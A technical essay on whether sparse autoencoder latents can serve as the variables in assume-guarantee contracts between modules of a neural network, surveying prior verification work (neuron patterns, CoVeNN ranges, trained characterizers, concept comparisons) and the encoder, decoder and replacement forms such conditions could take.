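# Sparse autoencoder features as variables for interface contracts between neural network modules

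## Contracts between modules and the features of a sparse autoencoder

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove a statement about its output for every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Verification works on small networks but struggles with large ones. Software engineers have long handled this kind of problem by dividing a system into modules, proving something about each, and combining the results. For a neural network, this requires writing a condition on the numbers that pass from each module to the next. In a language model those numbers are activations, vectors with thousands of coordinates, and nobody knows in advance what a useful condition on them looks like. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool from interpretability research, rewrite such a vector as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. People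 can often recognise what an entry responds to, so the entries are natural candidates for the variables in these conditions. No published proof covers a whole language model in this way, though the parts exist separately in program verification and interpretability.

### Contracts and the composition rule

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a network as a function f from vectors to vectors and writes its properties as triples of a precondition on the input, the function call, and a postcondition on the result. The triple {P} f {Q} holds if, for every input that makes P true, the output makes Q true. A single counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, refutes the triple. The notation follows Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for proving programs correct. Albarghouthi's smallest example is the function x + 1 with precondition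 x ≤ 0.1 and postcondition "the result is at most 1", which fails at x = 0.1. A more practical example comes from ACAS Xu, a set of networks that give turning advice to aircraft. The network's score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500 if an intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast.

Nothing in the definition requires f to be a whole network. It can be a module, say a block of layers, and then P and Q together are the module's contract. Contracts join by a simple rule: if {P} f {Q} and {Q} g {R}, then {P} g after f {R}. The proof takes one sentence. Pick any input that satisfies P; f turns it into something that satisfies Q, and g turns that into something that satisfies R. With numbers:

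{0 ≤ x ≤ 1}  y = 2x + 1  {1 ≤ y ≤ 3}

{1 ≤ y ≤ 3}  u = max(0, y − 2)  {0 ≤ u ≤ 1}

So whenever x lies between 0 and 1, u does too, and checking the second line doesn't require looking at the first function. The two middle conditions need not match exactly, as long as the first implies the second. But a loose middle condition can weaken the final bound. Suppose the first proof had established only 0 ≤ y ≤ 4. The second module could then guarantee only u ≤ 2. The bound u ≤ 1 would still be true of the whole system, but these two proofs would no longer establish it.

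This style of proof is older than the notation. Albarghouthi describes a 1949 proof by Alan Turing that a small program computes factorials. Turing proved a lemma for every instruction and then combined the lemmas.

Assume-guarantee reasoning extends the idea to components whose dependencies are more complicated than a chain. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces this approach to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component has an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its own behaviour, which it must meet only while the environment meets the assumption. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) formally defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of conceivable system behaviours. A component satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours that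 lies in A also lies in G.

This adds two things to the bare chain of triples, the first of which is refinement. A contract that assumes less (a larger A) and guarantees more (a smaller G) can replace the original everywhere, because every component that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one. An engineer who retrains one module would then have to prove only that module's contract again.

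The second is a general formula for composition. The joint guarantee is the intersection of the individual guarantees. The joint assumption contains the behaviours that meet all the individual assumptions, plus every behaviour that breaks one of the guarantees. In the example above, a behaviour with x = 0.5 and y = 5 violates the second component's assumption, but it also breaks the first component's guarantee. A correct first component can never produce this behaviour, so the joint assumption can safely include it. The outside world only has to ensure the condition on x.

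Engineers already write contracts for whole networks. The method in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network alone from a safety property of the physical system it controls. A neural network solver checks that the network meets the specification, and a theorem prover handles the rest of the proof. Writing a contract between modules inside a network is harder because no engineer specified what should pass between them.

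### What a split saves and what it loses

Verifying a network with ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through) is NP-complete. A verifier that always reaches an answer may have to try both signs for every unit whose sign is undecided, which means about a trillion cases for 40 undecided units in the worst case. Two modules with 20 undecided units each, verified separately, need at most about two million cases in total. This reduction makes contracts attractive, but a loose condition at the cut can leave more units undecided in the second module than there would be in a proof of the whole network.

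Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured peak memory use of almost 27 gigabytes for a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The best bounds come from a backward pass that links the output to the input through every layer. If each GPU held its own group of layers, this pass would require the GPUs to keep sending one another full weight matrices, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected that plan. A contract at the boundary between modules would let the backward pass stop there.

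*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual competition, shows how far whole-network proofs currently reach. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, but mostly on small networks. ACAS Xu has 13,000 parameters and the vision transformers about 70,000. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounts for 18 of the problems. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the proof covers only the classifier that takes this vector, which has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. Proof attempts can time out even on mid-sized networks. In a set of 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, 2,994 were still unresolved after 1,000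 seconds each.

Splitting a network can loosen the bounds on its output, as a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, let the first layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the second compute y₁ + y₂. The result is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. Suppose we split the network after the first layer and write the condition there as a range for each coordinate. The tightest ranges for y₁ and y₂ are both −2 to 2, which imply only that the sum lies between −4 and 4. They omit the fact that y₁ and y₂ cannot both be large at once. This loss of precision compounds with depth. When the two researchers used separate ranges for some inner layers of a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds moved by more than 700 from the reference values.

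The conditions researchers have placed at inner layers so far are mostly boxes like this one. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), for example, uses a box condition to fit half a network onto special hardware. In the toy example, the condition −2 ≤ y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 is better and loses nothing, because it bounds a direction, the sum, instead of each coordinate separately. Such directions are harder to find when there are thousands of coordinates, and interpretability methods offer a way to look for them.

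### Neurons, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A transformer carries information about each token in a running sum called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Separating two blocks of layers means cutting through this stream. The stream is 2,048 to 5,120 coordinates wide in the models covered by *Qwen-Scope* (2026), an open suite of SAEs from the Qwen team.

Conditions on single coordinates, or on single neurons inside a layer, can be hard to interpret because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. A reader might learn nothing from a correct proof that some neuron stays below 3. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all have their own axis and their directions overlap.

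Three features can be stored in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is active, with value 1, readouts along the first and third directions each give −½. This is interference, and a ReLU sets it to zero, so all three values are recovered correctly. If the first and second features are both active with value 1, each reads ½. This kind of storage works as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general version precise and warns that rotating orthogonal feature directions away from the neuron axes also produces polysemantic neurons, even though the features don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Whether the cause is superposition or rotation, directions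 are a better place to look for meaning than individual neurons.

An SAE learns such directions from data. Write a for the activation. The encoder computes a longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation â:

z = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D z + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. The coordinates of z are the latents. The columns d₁, d₂, … of D form the dictionary, one direction per latent, so that â is the offset c plus a weighted sum of directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to make the following quantity small on average:

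‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is needed because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to match, without making the latents any sparser.

ReLU, the oldest choice of encoder function, sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero, which makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets all others to zero.

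The residual, e = a − â, is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, and is unrelated to the residual stream. The equation a = â + e holds exactly for every activation because it defines e. The residual is substantial. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds roughly a fifth of the variance unexplained for two public SAEs on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models.

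Public dictionaries are large. *Qwen-Scope* offers dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents, which is 16 to 64 times the width of the activation, with 50 or 100 active at a time. Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, comes in sizes of 32,000 and 128,000, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page lists four sizes between 16,000 and a million. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million latents, though about 65 percent of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. This sparsity is the main attraction for contracts, because a condition might have to mention only a few dozen variables out of the whole dictionary.

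A chain of contracts also needs a dictionary at every cut between modules, and several models already have dictionaries for every layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *Gemma Scope*. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists several later suites with the same coverage.

### Latents and features

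Interpretability papers often use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE, as Templeton and colleagues do, and for something the network itself is supposed to represent. The two meanings must be kept separate in proofs. A unit of the SAE, or latent, is a number computed from the activation with the encoder formula. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Whether a given latent captures a feature must be tested empirically.

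A verifier works only with latents, so the condition "latent 31,164,353 is zero" has an exact meaning even if no one knows what that latent represents. A person reading the condition, however, has to interpret the latent. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, it responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, though it also fires weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. A high value is therefore good evidence of the bridge. A zero is weaker evidence that the text does not mention the bridge, because that inference depends on how reliably the latent fires when the bridge comes up, which Templeton and colleagues report was harder to measure. This matters for safety conditions, which tend to require that something be absent.

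Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score therefore does not establish that a latent's label is right. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about contracts in general, which are insufficient if the interface fails to preserve the meaning they depend on. The English sentence attached to a composed proof could be false even if every step of the proof is valid.

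### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

The triples so far are worst-case guarantees, which cover every input that satisfies P, including inputs no user would type. A statistical guarantee concerns inputs drawn from some distribution and allows a stated rate of failure, usually with a stated confidence that the true rate is no higher. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract (A, G) as the probability that "A implies G" is true in a random run of the system. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if A holds in only 1 percent of runs and G fails in all of them, the probability of satisfying the contract is still 99 percent.

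Worst-case triples can be chained without weakening the guarantee, but the failure rates of statistical ones add up. If each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B has a contract that fails on at most 1 percent of inputs, we can only conclude that the chain fails on at most 36 percent. Even this bound holds only if each module was tested on the activations it actually receives from the module before it.

SAEs are trained to minimise an average loss, so a low loss sets no limit on the residual for any particular input. The Qwen team filtered out extremely large activations to stabilise training, but a worst-case proof must cover them unless its precondition excludes them. Statistical methods scale to larger networks than worst-case proofs do. NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, includes such a method, but Ladner and colleagues note that it yields "only probabilistic guarantees".

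### The question in exact form

A middle condition Q always exists. For any module f and precondition P, the exact set of activations that f can produce from P is a perfect Q, but computing it is normally as hard as solving the original problem, and the result is impossible to read. A box of coordinate ranges takes little compute, but it discards correlations that the next module may depend on, and it is hardly more readable. Conditions over latents would have to preserve more of these correlations and be easier to read than the box, while taking far less compute than the exact set. For a network cut into modules with a sparse autoencoder at each interface, the question is whether P and Q can be written over latents so that each module's proof is feasible and the composed statement is meaningful to a person.

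## Earlier attempts to state conditions at an inner layer

Other researchers have placed conditions inside neural networks and built proofs on them, using variables other than SAE latents. Some of the proofs that used single neurons were complete, but a person could learn little from their conditions. Researchers who instead used properties that a person would recognise, such as a bend in the road, had to assume part of the argument. Some doubt that a readable condition inside a network is possible. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* puts its contract around the whole network on the ground that a network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition".

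### Neuron patterns as a midpoint

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used a very coarse description of a layer: which of its ReLU neurons are on (positive) and which are off (zero). A pattern σ fixes the status of some neurons and leaves the others free. To prove that every input satisfying A leads to an output satisfying B, they look for a pattern that splits the work into two smaller proofs:

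A ⇒ σ, on the layers up to the cut

σ ⇒ B, on the layers after it

This is the composition rule with σ as the middle condition. In their smallest example, the last hidden layer has two neurons, v₁ and v₂, and the outputs are y₁ = v₁ − v₂ and y₂ = v₂ − v₁. If v₁ is on and v₂ is off, then y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative whatever the size of v₁, so the network predicts the first class.

In larger networks, they learn patterns from data. They run the network on many inputs, record which neurons in a layer are on, and fit a decision tree that predicts from this record whether the output satisfies B. Each path to a leaf where B held for every input gives a candidate pattern. They then use a solver to try to prove that the pattern implies B. If the solver finds a counterexample, they fix the on/off state of more neurons and try again.

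They tested the method on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each of three properties required the network to advise "clear of conflict" throughout some region of inputs. Proving the first property took 31 minutes for the whole network and 7 minutes when the proof was split in two, with 5 minutes for the layers after the cut and 2 for those before it. But the pattern the tree had found was too weak, and they could prove the part after the cut only by fixing the on/off states of 48 of the 50 neurons in the fifth layer. That leaves four possible on/off combinations out of about 10¹⁵. The split succeeded because the on/off states in the fifth layer are almost the same for all inputs in this region.

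No single pattern covered either of the other two regions. The best one covered 5,276 of the 7,618 training inputs in the second region and 256 of the 441 in the third. So Gopinath and colleagues split each region into many pieces, partly along the on/off patterns of training inputs, and checked the pieces in parallel. A direct proof of the second property had timed out after 12 hours. With the region split, the first batch of jobs took about an hour, and the longest job in the second batch took 2 hours 10 minutes. For the third property, splitting reduced the time from 5 hours to 6 minutes plus an hour and a half for the longest job. These are waiting times for parallel jobs, so they don't show how much computation the method saved. Each job also ran all the way from the input to the advice, so these proofs divide the problem into cases. Only the proof of the first property uses a condition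 at the cut.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a tool and added numerical thresholds to the on/off conditions. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 over the range of values that the matching training images produce. The rule applies to the last dense layer, which has ten neurons. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and caps each of the other nine, so it nearly restates the conclusion. A rule for the digit 2 at the previous layer, which has 32 neurons, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes the solver had ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the rest. Moving the cut towards the output makes a sufficient condition easier to find, but it leaves more of the network for the first proof to cover.

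The same tool also produced rules for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 497 images and a layer with 263,168 activation values. A rule for recognising CLIP's correct classifications had 100 percent precision on the training images and 67 percent on the test images. For the rule recognising incorrect classifications, precision fell from 100 percent to 36 percent. No proof of either rule was attempted. With so many variables and so few examples, some neurons will separate the examples by chance, and a search through a dictionary of 100,000 latents would run the same risk.

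### Ranges that a verifier corrects

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) returns to the simplest condition at an inner layer, a range for each neuron, and gives a way to tighten it. Its tool, CoVeNN, splits a network into a few modules and runs an existing verifier on each. The paper explains the procedure with a network whose first module has two outputs, n₁ and n₂, and whose final outputs should satisfy y₁ > y₂.

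The verifier first computes ranges that certainly hold, −5 to 5 for n₁ and −10 to 10 for n₂, but they are too loose for the second module's proof. CoVeNN then searches for extreme values that the first module actually reaches and finds −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. These ranges come from samples, so they probably miss some reachable values, and CoVeNN tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier can't prove these, but the failed attempt shows how far to widen them. If a proof of n₁ ≤ 3 falls short by 1, the verifier has proved n₁ ≤ 4. The corrected ranges, −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, are tight enough for the second module's proof to succeed.

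Duong and colleagues tried this on seven image networks with 20 properties each. All 140 were robustness properties, which hold when small changes to one particular image leave the network's output the same or nearly the same. NeuralSAT, a leading verifier, proved 14 of them when run on whole networks, and α,β-CROWN proved 11. CoVeNN proved 95 with NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier and 59 with α,β-CROWN. The largest network has 110 layers, about a million neurons and 706,000 parameters. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, neither verifier alone could settle any of that network's 20 properties, but CoVeNN split the network into three modules and proved 13.

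Much of the gain came from saving memory. With the tightening step switched off, CoVeNN still proved 45 properties, including the same 13 on the largest network. Tightening mattered more on other networks. It raised the number proved from 9 to 18 on a 56-layer network, and from 0 to 19 on one of the image-reconstruction networks.

CoVeNN's guarantees hold in the worst case and both halves are proved, so it is the best evidence so far that contracts between modules can extend verification. It also shows that the losses from box conditions can be manageable. But the circumstances were favourable, because each property covered only inputs close to a single image, so the activations could vary only slightly, and no network needed more than two cuts. A contract about everything a language model might read would have to cover a far larger set.

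### A trained classifier as the condition

For a network that steers a car from camera images, even the precondition is hard to write, because nobody has a formula over pixels for "the road bends to the right". In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) used a second network in place of the formula. This network, the characterizer h, takes the activation at a late layer as input and outputs 1 if the image has the property. They trained h on human-labelled images until it classified all of them correctly.

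The solver then looks for an activation n for which h(n) = 1 and the remaining layers give a forbidden output. If none exists, the network's output is safe whenever h(n) = 1. The solver needs only h and the last few layers, so the size of the rest of the network doesn't affect the search.

It lacks a proof for the first module and relies on two assumptions instead. Cheng and colleagues assume that h is right about every possible image. Without this assumption, there is some probability γ that an image has the property while h outputs 0. The proof doesn't cover such images, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. They also assume that activations stay within the range seen in training, because otherwise the solver can return activations that no real road image would produce. A monitor checks this assumption while the car drives and raises a warning if an activation leaves the range.

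They applied the method to a network developed by Audi, using images from a stretch of German motorway. Under the two assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect the network itself is the cause. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too coarse, so in some cases they also bounded the differences between neighbouring neurons. This is the same remedy as bounding y₁ + y₂ in the toy example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

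Some properties had no usable characterizer. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the trained classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the late layers discarding information about such traffic, because the steering output doesn't depend on it. If they are right, the position of the cut limits which properties a contract can include, and a better classifier would not help.

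### Concepts read through a second model

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a classifier for each property. The only basic statement about concepts in its specification language, Con_spec, is that one concept is stronger than another in a given image. An engineer can combine these comparisons with statements about the predicted class. For example, if the network predicts "truck", "wheels" should be stronger than "ears".

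CLIP supplies the meaning of "stronger". It turns images and captions into vectors in a common space, so the average vector q of several captions about wheels gives a direction for that concept. The network under study was a ResNet18 image classifier with its own activation space, and Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear map with an offset, z = Ma + d, from its activation a to CLIP's space. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between z and q. When the statement compares two concepts, the length of z cancels, which leaves

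(q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖) · (Ma + d) > 0

This is a linear inequality in a, so "wheels over ears" is a condition on one direction in the activation space, with one threshold. The layer after the cut was also linear, and the solver handled each specification within seconds.

The dataset has labels for 18 concepts. The researchers used these to form 522 comparisons that they expected to hold for its ten classes. They kept the comparisons that held on more than 95 percent of training images and checked them inside boxes around the activations of each class. The properties "hold only in small regions", they found. Splitting a class into smaller boxes, using the neuron patterns of Gopinath and colleagues, reduced the violations. Three of the boxes had no violations, but each contained only one valid activation.

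The map from the ResNet to CLIP is imperfect, accounting for about 79 percent of the variance in CLIP's vectors on test images. In one case, the ResNet misclassified a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When CLIP's classifier received the ResNet's activation through the map, it also output "ship". Mangal and colleagues take this as evidence that the two spaces don't match exactly, but "ship" may be the more useful output for explaining the ResNet's error. Their proofs are valid for concept strength as the map defines it, and they checked only statistically that this definition agrees with human judgement.

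These results differ from a contract between modules in two ways. The boxes come from data, so there is no proof that the earlier layers map every relevant image into them. The published results also concentrate on specifications that state what a prediction implies about the concepts. A contract needs a condition on the concepts that guarantees what the next module will do, which Con_spec can also express.

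### A contract between a classifier and its parts

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) use "contract" for a different relation in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. They split a classifier into one smaller network per class, side by side, and ask whether the parts together still behave like the original. Their semantic contract requires the combined parts to agree with the original near its decision boundary, where small changes to an input can change the predicted class. It also requires each part to be substantially smaller than the original and to share no more than a set fraction of its units with any other part.

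The second requirement rules out a trivial solution. One pruning method's output differed from the original's on only 1 percent of the test inputs nearest the boundary, but its parts overlapped by 99 percent. Using the exact set of reachable activations as the middle condition is similarly trivial.

Lee and colleagues allowed 10 percent disagreement on the fifth of inputs closest to the boundary. A small BERT language model met the contract on one text classification task, with 5 percent disagreement, and failed on another, with 21 percent. Two image models also failed. The researchers attribute the pattern to architecture and suggest that language models keep information about each class in more separable places. The results are weak support for this explanation, because the same language model failed one of its two tasks. The evidence also comes from samples, so it can't support a worst-case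 guarantee. Sampling near the boundary is still useful for testing a middle condition, because a condition can look sufficient on average and fail where the next module's output is about to change.

### Five tests for a contract variable

A contract variable must first be *computable*, meaning that it is a fixed function of the activation at the interface. Otherwise the two modules' proofs could be about different things. The characterizer's output is such a function, but "the road bends right" is not.

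The variables must also be *sufficient* for the next proof. Suppose two activations agree on every contract variable, but the next module's output satisfies R for only one of them. Any condition on these variables admits both activations or neither, so it can guarantee R only by excluding both. A sufficient condition must still be loose enough for the previous module to establish, and CoVeNN's first guess of −3 to 3 was too tight.

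*Tractability* depends on how the variable is defined, because the solver has to handle that definition along with the module. Neuron statuses, ranges and concept comparisons reduce to linear inequalities. A characterizer is itself a network, so it adds its neurons to the problem.

A variable is *stable* if it keeps its identity when the model or, for SAE latents, the dictionary is retrained. Without stability, retraining one module would force engineers to rewrite the contracts of its neighbours. None of the four approaches comes with a retraining experiment, so we have to judge their stability from how they are constructed. A list of 48 neuron statuses is specific to one network. CoVeNN's ranges are too, but the tool can compute new ones automatically. Concept names survive retraining, but engineers must refit the map or characterizer behind them.

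Finally, the variable should be *meaningful* to a person, who otherwise can't tell whether the contract says anything worth proving.

| Variables | Computable | Sufficient | Tractable | Stable | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron patterns | Yes | In one full midpoint proof, with 48 of 50 neurons fixed | On small networks | No | Rarely |
| CoVeNN's ranges | Yes | For 95 of 140 robustness properties | Up to 110 layers | No, but recomputed automatically | No |
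| Trained characterizers | Yes, if the layer keeps the information | For some properties, within an assumed range | Yes, for the last layers | Name only | Yes, if they generalize |
| Con_spec comparisons | Yes, through a fitted map | Not shown | Yes, with a linear last layer | Name only | Yes, as far as the map is accurate |

Only the first two approaches produced proofs of both halves, and their variables are hard for people to interpret. The two approaches with readable variables left the first module unproved, largely because their preconditions cannot be stated exactly in terms of pixels. Exact preconditions are slightly easier to write for language models, because their input is a string of tokens. For example, "the prompt does not contain this word" is exact, although "the prompt is not about this bridge" is not.

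## Three ways to write a condition in SAE latents

SAE latents meet the computability requirement because the encoder maps each activation to exactly one code. But a clause such as "latent 1 is at least 1" can enter a proof in three ways. It can constrain the activation the network actually produced, an activation assembled from dictionary directions, or a modified network that runs on reconstructions. The clause is written the same way in all three cases, but a proof about one does not apply to the others.

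A small example keeps them apart. The activation a has three coordinates, and the SAE has two latents:

z₁ = ReLU(a₁)

z₂ = ReLU(a₂)

The decoder returns each latent to its own axis, so the reconstruction is â = (z₁, z₂, 0). Nothing reads a₃. The next module computes

g(a) = a₁ − a₂ + 2a₃

and its postcondition requires a positive result. The proposed middle condition is z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≤ 0.2.

### Encoder conditions

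An encoder condition constrains the latents computed from the true activation. In the example, it amounts to a₁ ≥ 1 and a₂ ≤ 0.2. It does not use the decoder, so it is exact no matter how poor the reconstruction is.

It does not guarantee the postcondition. The activation (1, 0.2, −0.5) satisfies both clauses, but g gives 1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.2. Stricter thresholds don't help. If the contract required z₁ ≥ 100 and z₂ = 0, the activation (100, 0, −51) would still give −2. The latents fail the test of sufficiency because (1, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0.2, −0.5) have the same code but give different outputs, 0.8 and −0.2.

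An SAE could easily end up with such a blind spot, because the reconstruction loss depends on the size of an error and not on what the next module does with it. If a₃ is usually close to zero, leaving it out adds little to the loss, even though g doubles it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, describes a partial remedy. Some of the SAEs were fine-tuned with an extra penalty on how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This should favour directions that later layers use, but the penalty is again an average over training text.

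The latent values don't determine the activation, even though real dictionaries have more latents than the activation has coordinates and so can cover every direction. Suppose 100 latents are active in a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates. Their values fix 100 linear functions of the activation. For each inactive latent, we know only that its score, the number the encoder computes before the ReLU, is at or below the cutoff. Unless some inactive score is exactly at the cutoff, the activation can move slightly in at least 1,948 dimensions without changing any latent.

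Zeros do carry some information. With a third latent z₃ = ReLU(−a₃ − 0.3), the clause z₃ = 0 would imply a₃ ≥ −0.3, and the output would be at least 0.2. A long enough list of zeros might therefore replace a bound on the residual, if the dictionary contains latents in the right directions. But such a condition could need thousands of clauses, and the reason for using an SAE was to keep the list short.

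### Decoder conditions

A decoder condition describes the activation from the dictionary's side:

a = D z + c + r, with z in C and ‖r‖ ≤ ρ

Here C is a set of allowed codes, r is a remainder and ρ is a limit on the length of r. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) writes activations in nearly the same form, as a weighted sum of concept directions plus a residual, but it doesn't limit the residual's size, and a proof needs that limit. In the example, any ρ below 0.5 excludes the activation (1, 0.2, −0.5), and a small enough ρ guarantees a positive output.

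As written, the decoder condition requires only that some suitable code exists, not that the encoder produces it. With ρ = 0.1 and the activation (0.95, 0.1, 0), the encoder gives z₁ = 0.95, which violates z₁ ≥ 1. But the decoder condition holds, because the code (1, 0.1) with remainder (−0.05, 0, 0) adds up to the same activation. In a trained SAE the two sides can differ further, because a latent's encoder and decoder directions may differ. McDougall and colleagues start the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix and then let the two diverge during training. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts on which the encoder activates it, so we can infer little from that label about a code that merely fits the equation.

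We can fix this by requiring z to be the code the encoder produces. The remainder r is then the residual e, and the condition becomes an encoder condition with the added requirement ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

An encoder condition can ignore latents that the contract doesn't mention, but a decoder condition has to limit every latent in the dictionary, for instance by setting the unmentioned ones to zero or capping their sum. If those latents were free, a dictionary with directions pointing every way could build almost any activation from positive amounts of them, and the condition would exclude almost nothing. The proof therefore involves all the latents, even though a person may have to read only a few dozen clauses.

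### Replacement conditions

Researchers often evaluate an SAE by running the network with â in place of a and comparing its predictions with the original network's. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which presents a framework for certifying SAEs, calls the modified network an "SAE-based proxy". A replacement condition is a condition proved about this proxy.

Such proofs are much easier. In the example, g(â) = z₁ − z₂, which is at least 0.8 whenever the middle condition holds. The latents are automatically sufficient because the next module's input depends only on the code. But the theorem is about the proxy, whose output can differ from the original network's. On (1, 0.2, −0.5), the proxy outputs 0.8 and the original outputs −0.2.

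An engineer could deploy the proxy so that the theorem still applies, and accept any effect on the model's performance. Otherwise, the proof needs a bound on the distance between g(a) and g(â), which depends on the residual. A contract about the original network therefore needs a clause on the residual unless the latents determine everything the next module uses. Public SAEs have substantial residuals, so this clause matters in practice.

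The proxy also includes the coding rule. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* keeps the k largest latents, even for SAEs that originally used a different rule. Two proofs that use the same dictionary but different coding rules don't compose, so the contract has to specify both the rule and the weights.

### What the solver has to handle

A simple clause on a latent is easy to write as one linear inequality in the activation, like the concept comparisons in Con_spec. If u is the latent's score and the encoder uses ReLU, z ≥ 1 means u ≥ 1 and z ≤ 0.2 means u ≤ 0.2. A verifier can prove the clause about the first module by adding one linear output to that module. With JumpReLU, the clause is still one linear inequality, but the bound on u can differ. If the latent's threshold is 0.5, then z ≤ 0.2 means u ≤ 0.5, because the latent never takes a value between 0 and 0.5. *Projecting Assumptions*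 (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) states the general fact that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

For TopK they find a union of pyramid-shaped regions instead. This union need not be convex, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also notes, so a point midway between two activations that satisfy the clause can violate it. Suppose three latents have scores (1, 3, 0) on one activation and (1, 0, 3) on another, and the SAE keeps the top two. Latent 1 is active on both. Halfway between them, the scores are (1, 1.5, 1.5), so latent 1 is off even though its own score is still 1.

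Fixing the complete set of active latents makes the region convex again, but describing it takes many inequalities. Hindupur and colleagues count K(N − K) for K active latents out of N, one for every pair of an active and an inactive latent. With 50 active latents out of 32,000, that is about 1.6 million, compared with 32,000 for ReLU. Adding a variable t removes most of the difference, because every active score then only has to be at least t and every inactive score at most t.

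The residual clause is where the expense comes in. The residual is

e = a − D ReLU(E a + b) − c

and it contains the value of every latent, so the solver has to treat the encoder as one more hidden layer. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, explain that the standard exact methods all use one yes/no variable for each ReLU whose sign is undecided. If the score u is known to lie between −M and M, the constraints are

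z ≥ u, z ≥ 0

z ≤ u + M(1 − q), z ≤ M q, with q either 0 or 1

Setting q = 1 forces z = u, and setting q = 0 forces z = 0. The ACAS Xu network that Gopinath and colleagues split has 300 ReLUs. A dictionary of 32,000 latents could add 32,000 more ReLUs, and some public dictionaries are far larger.

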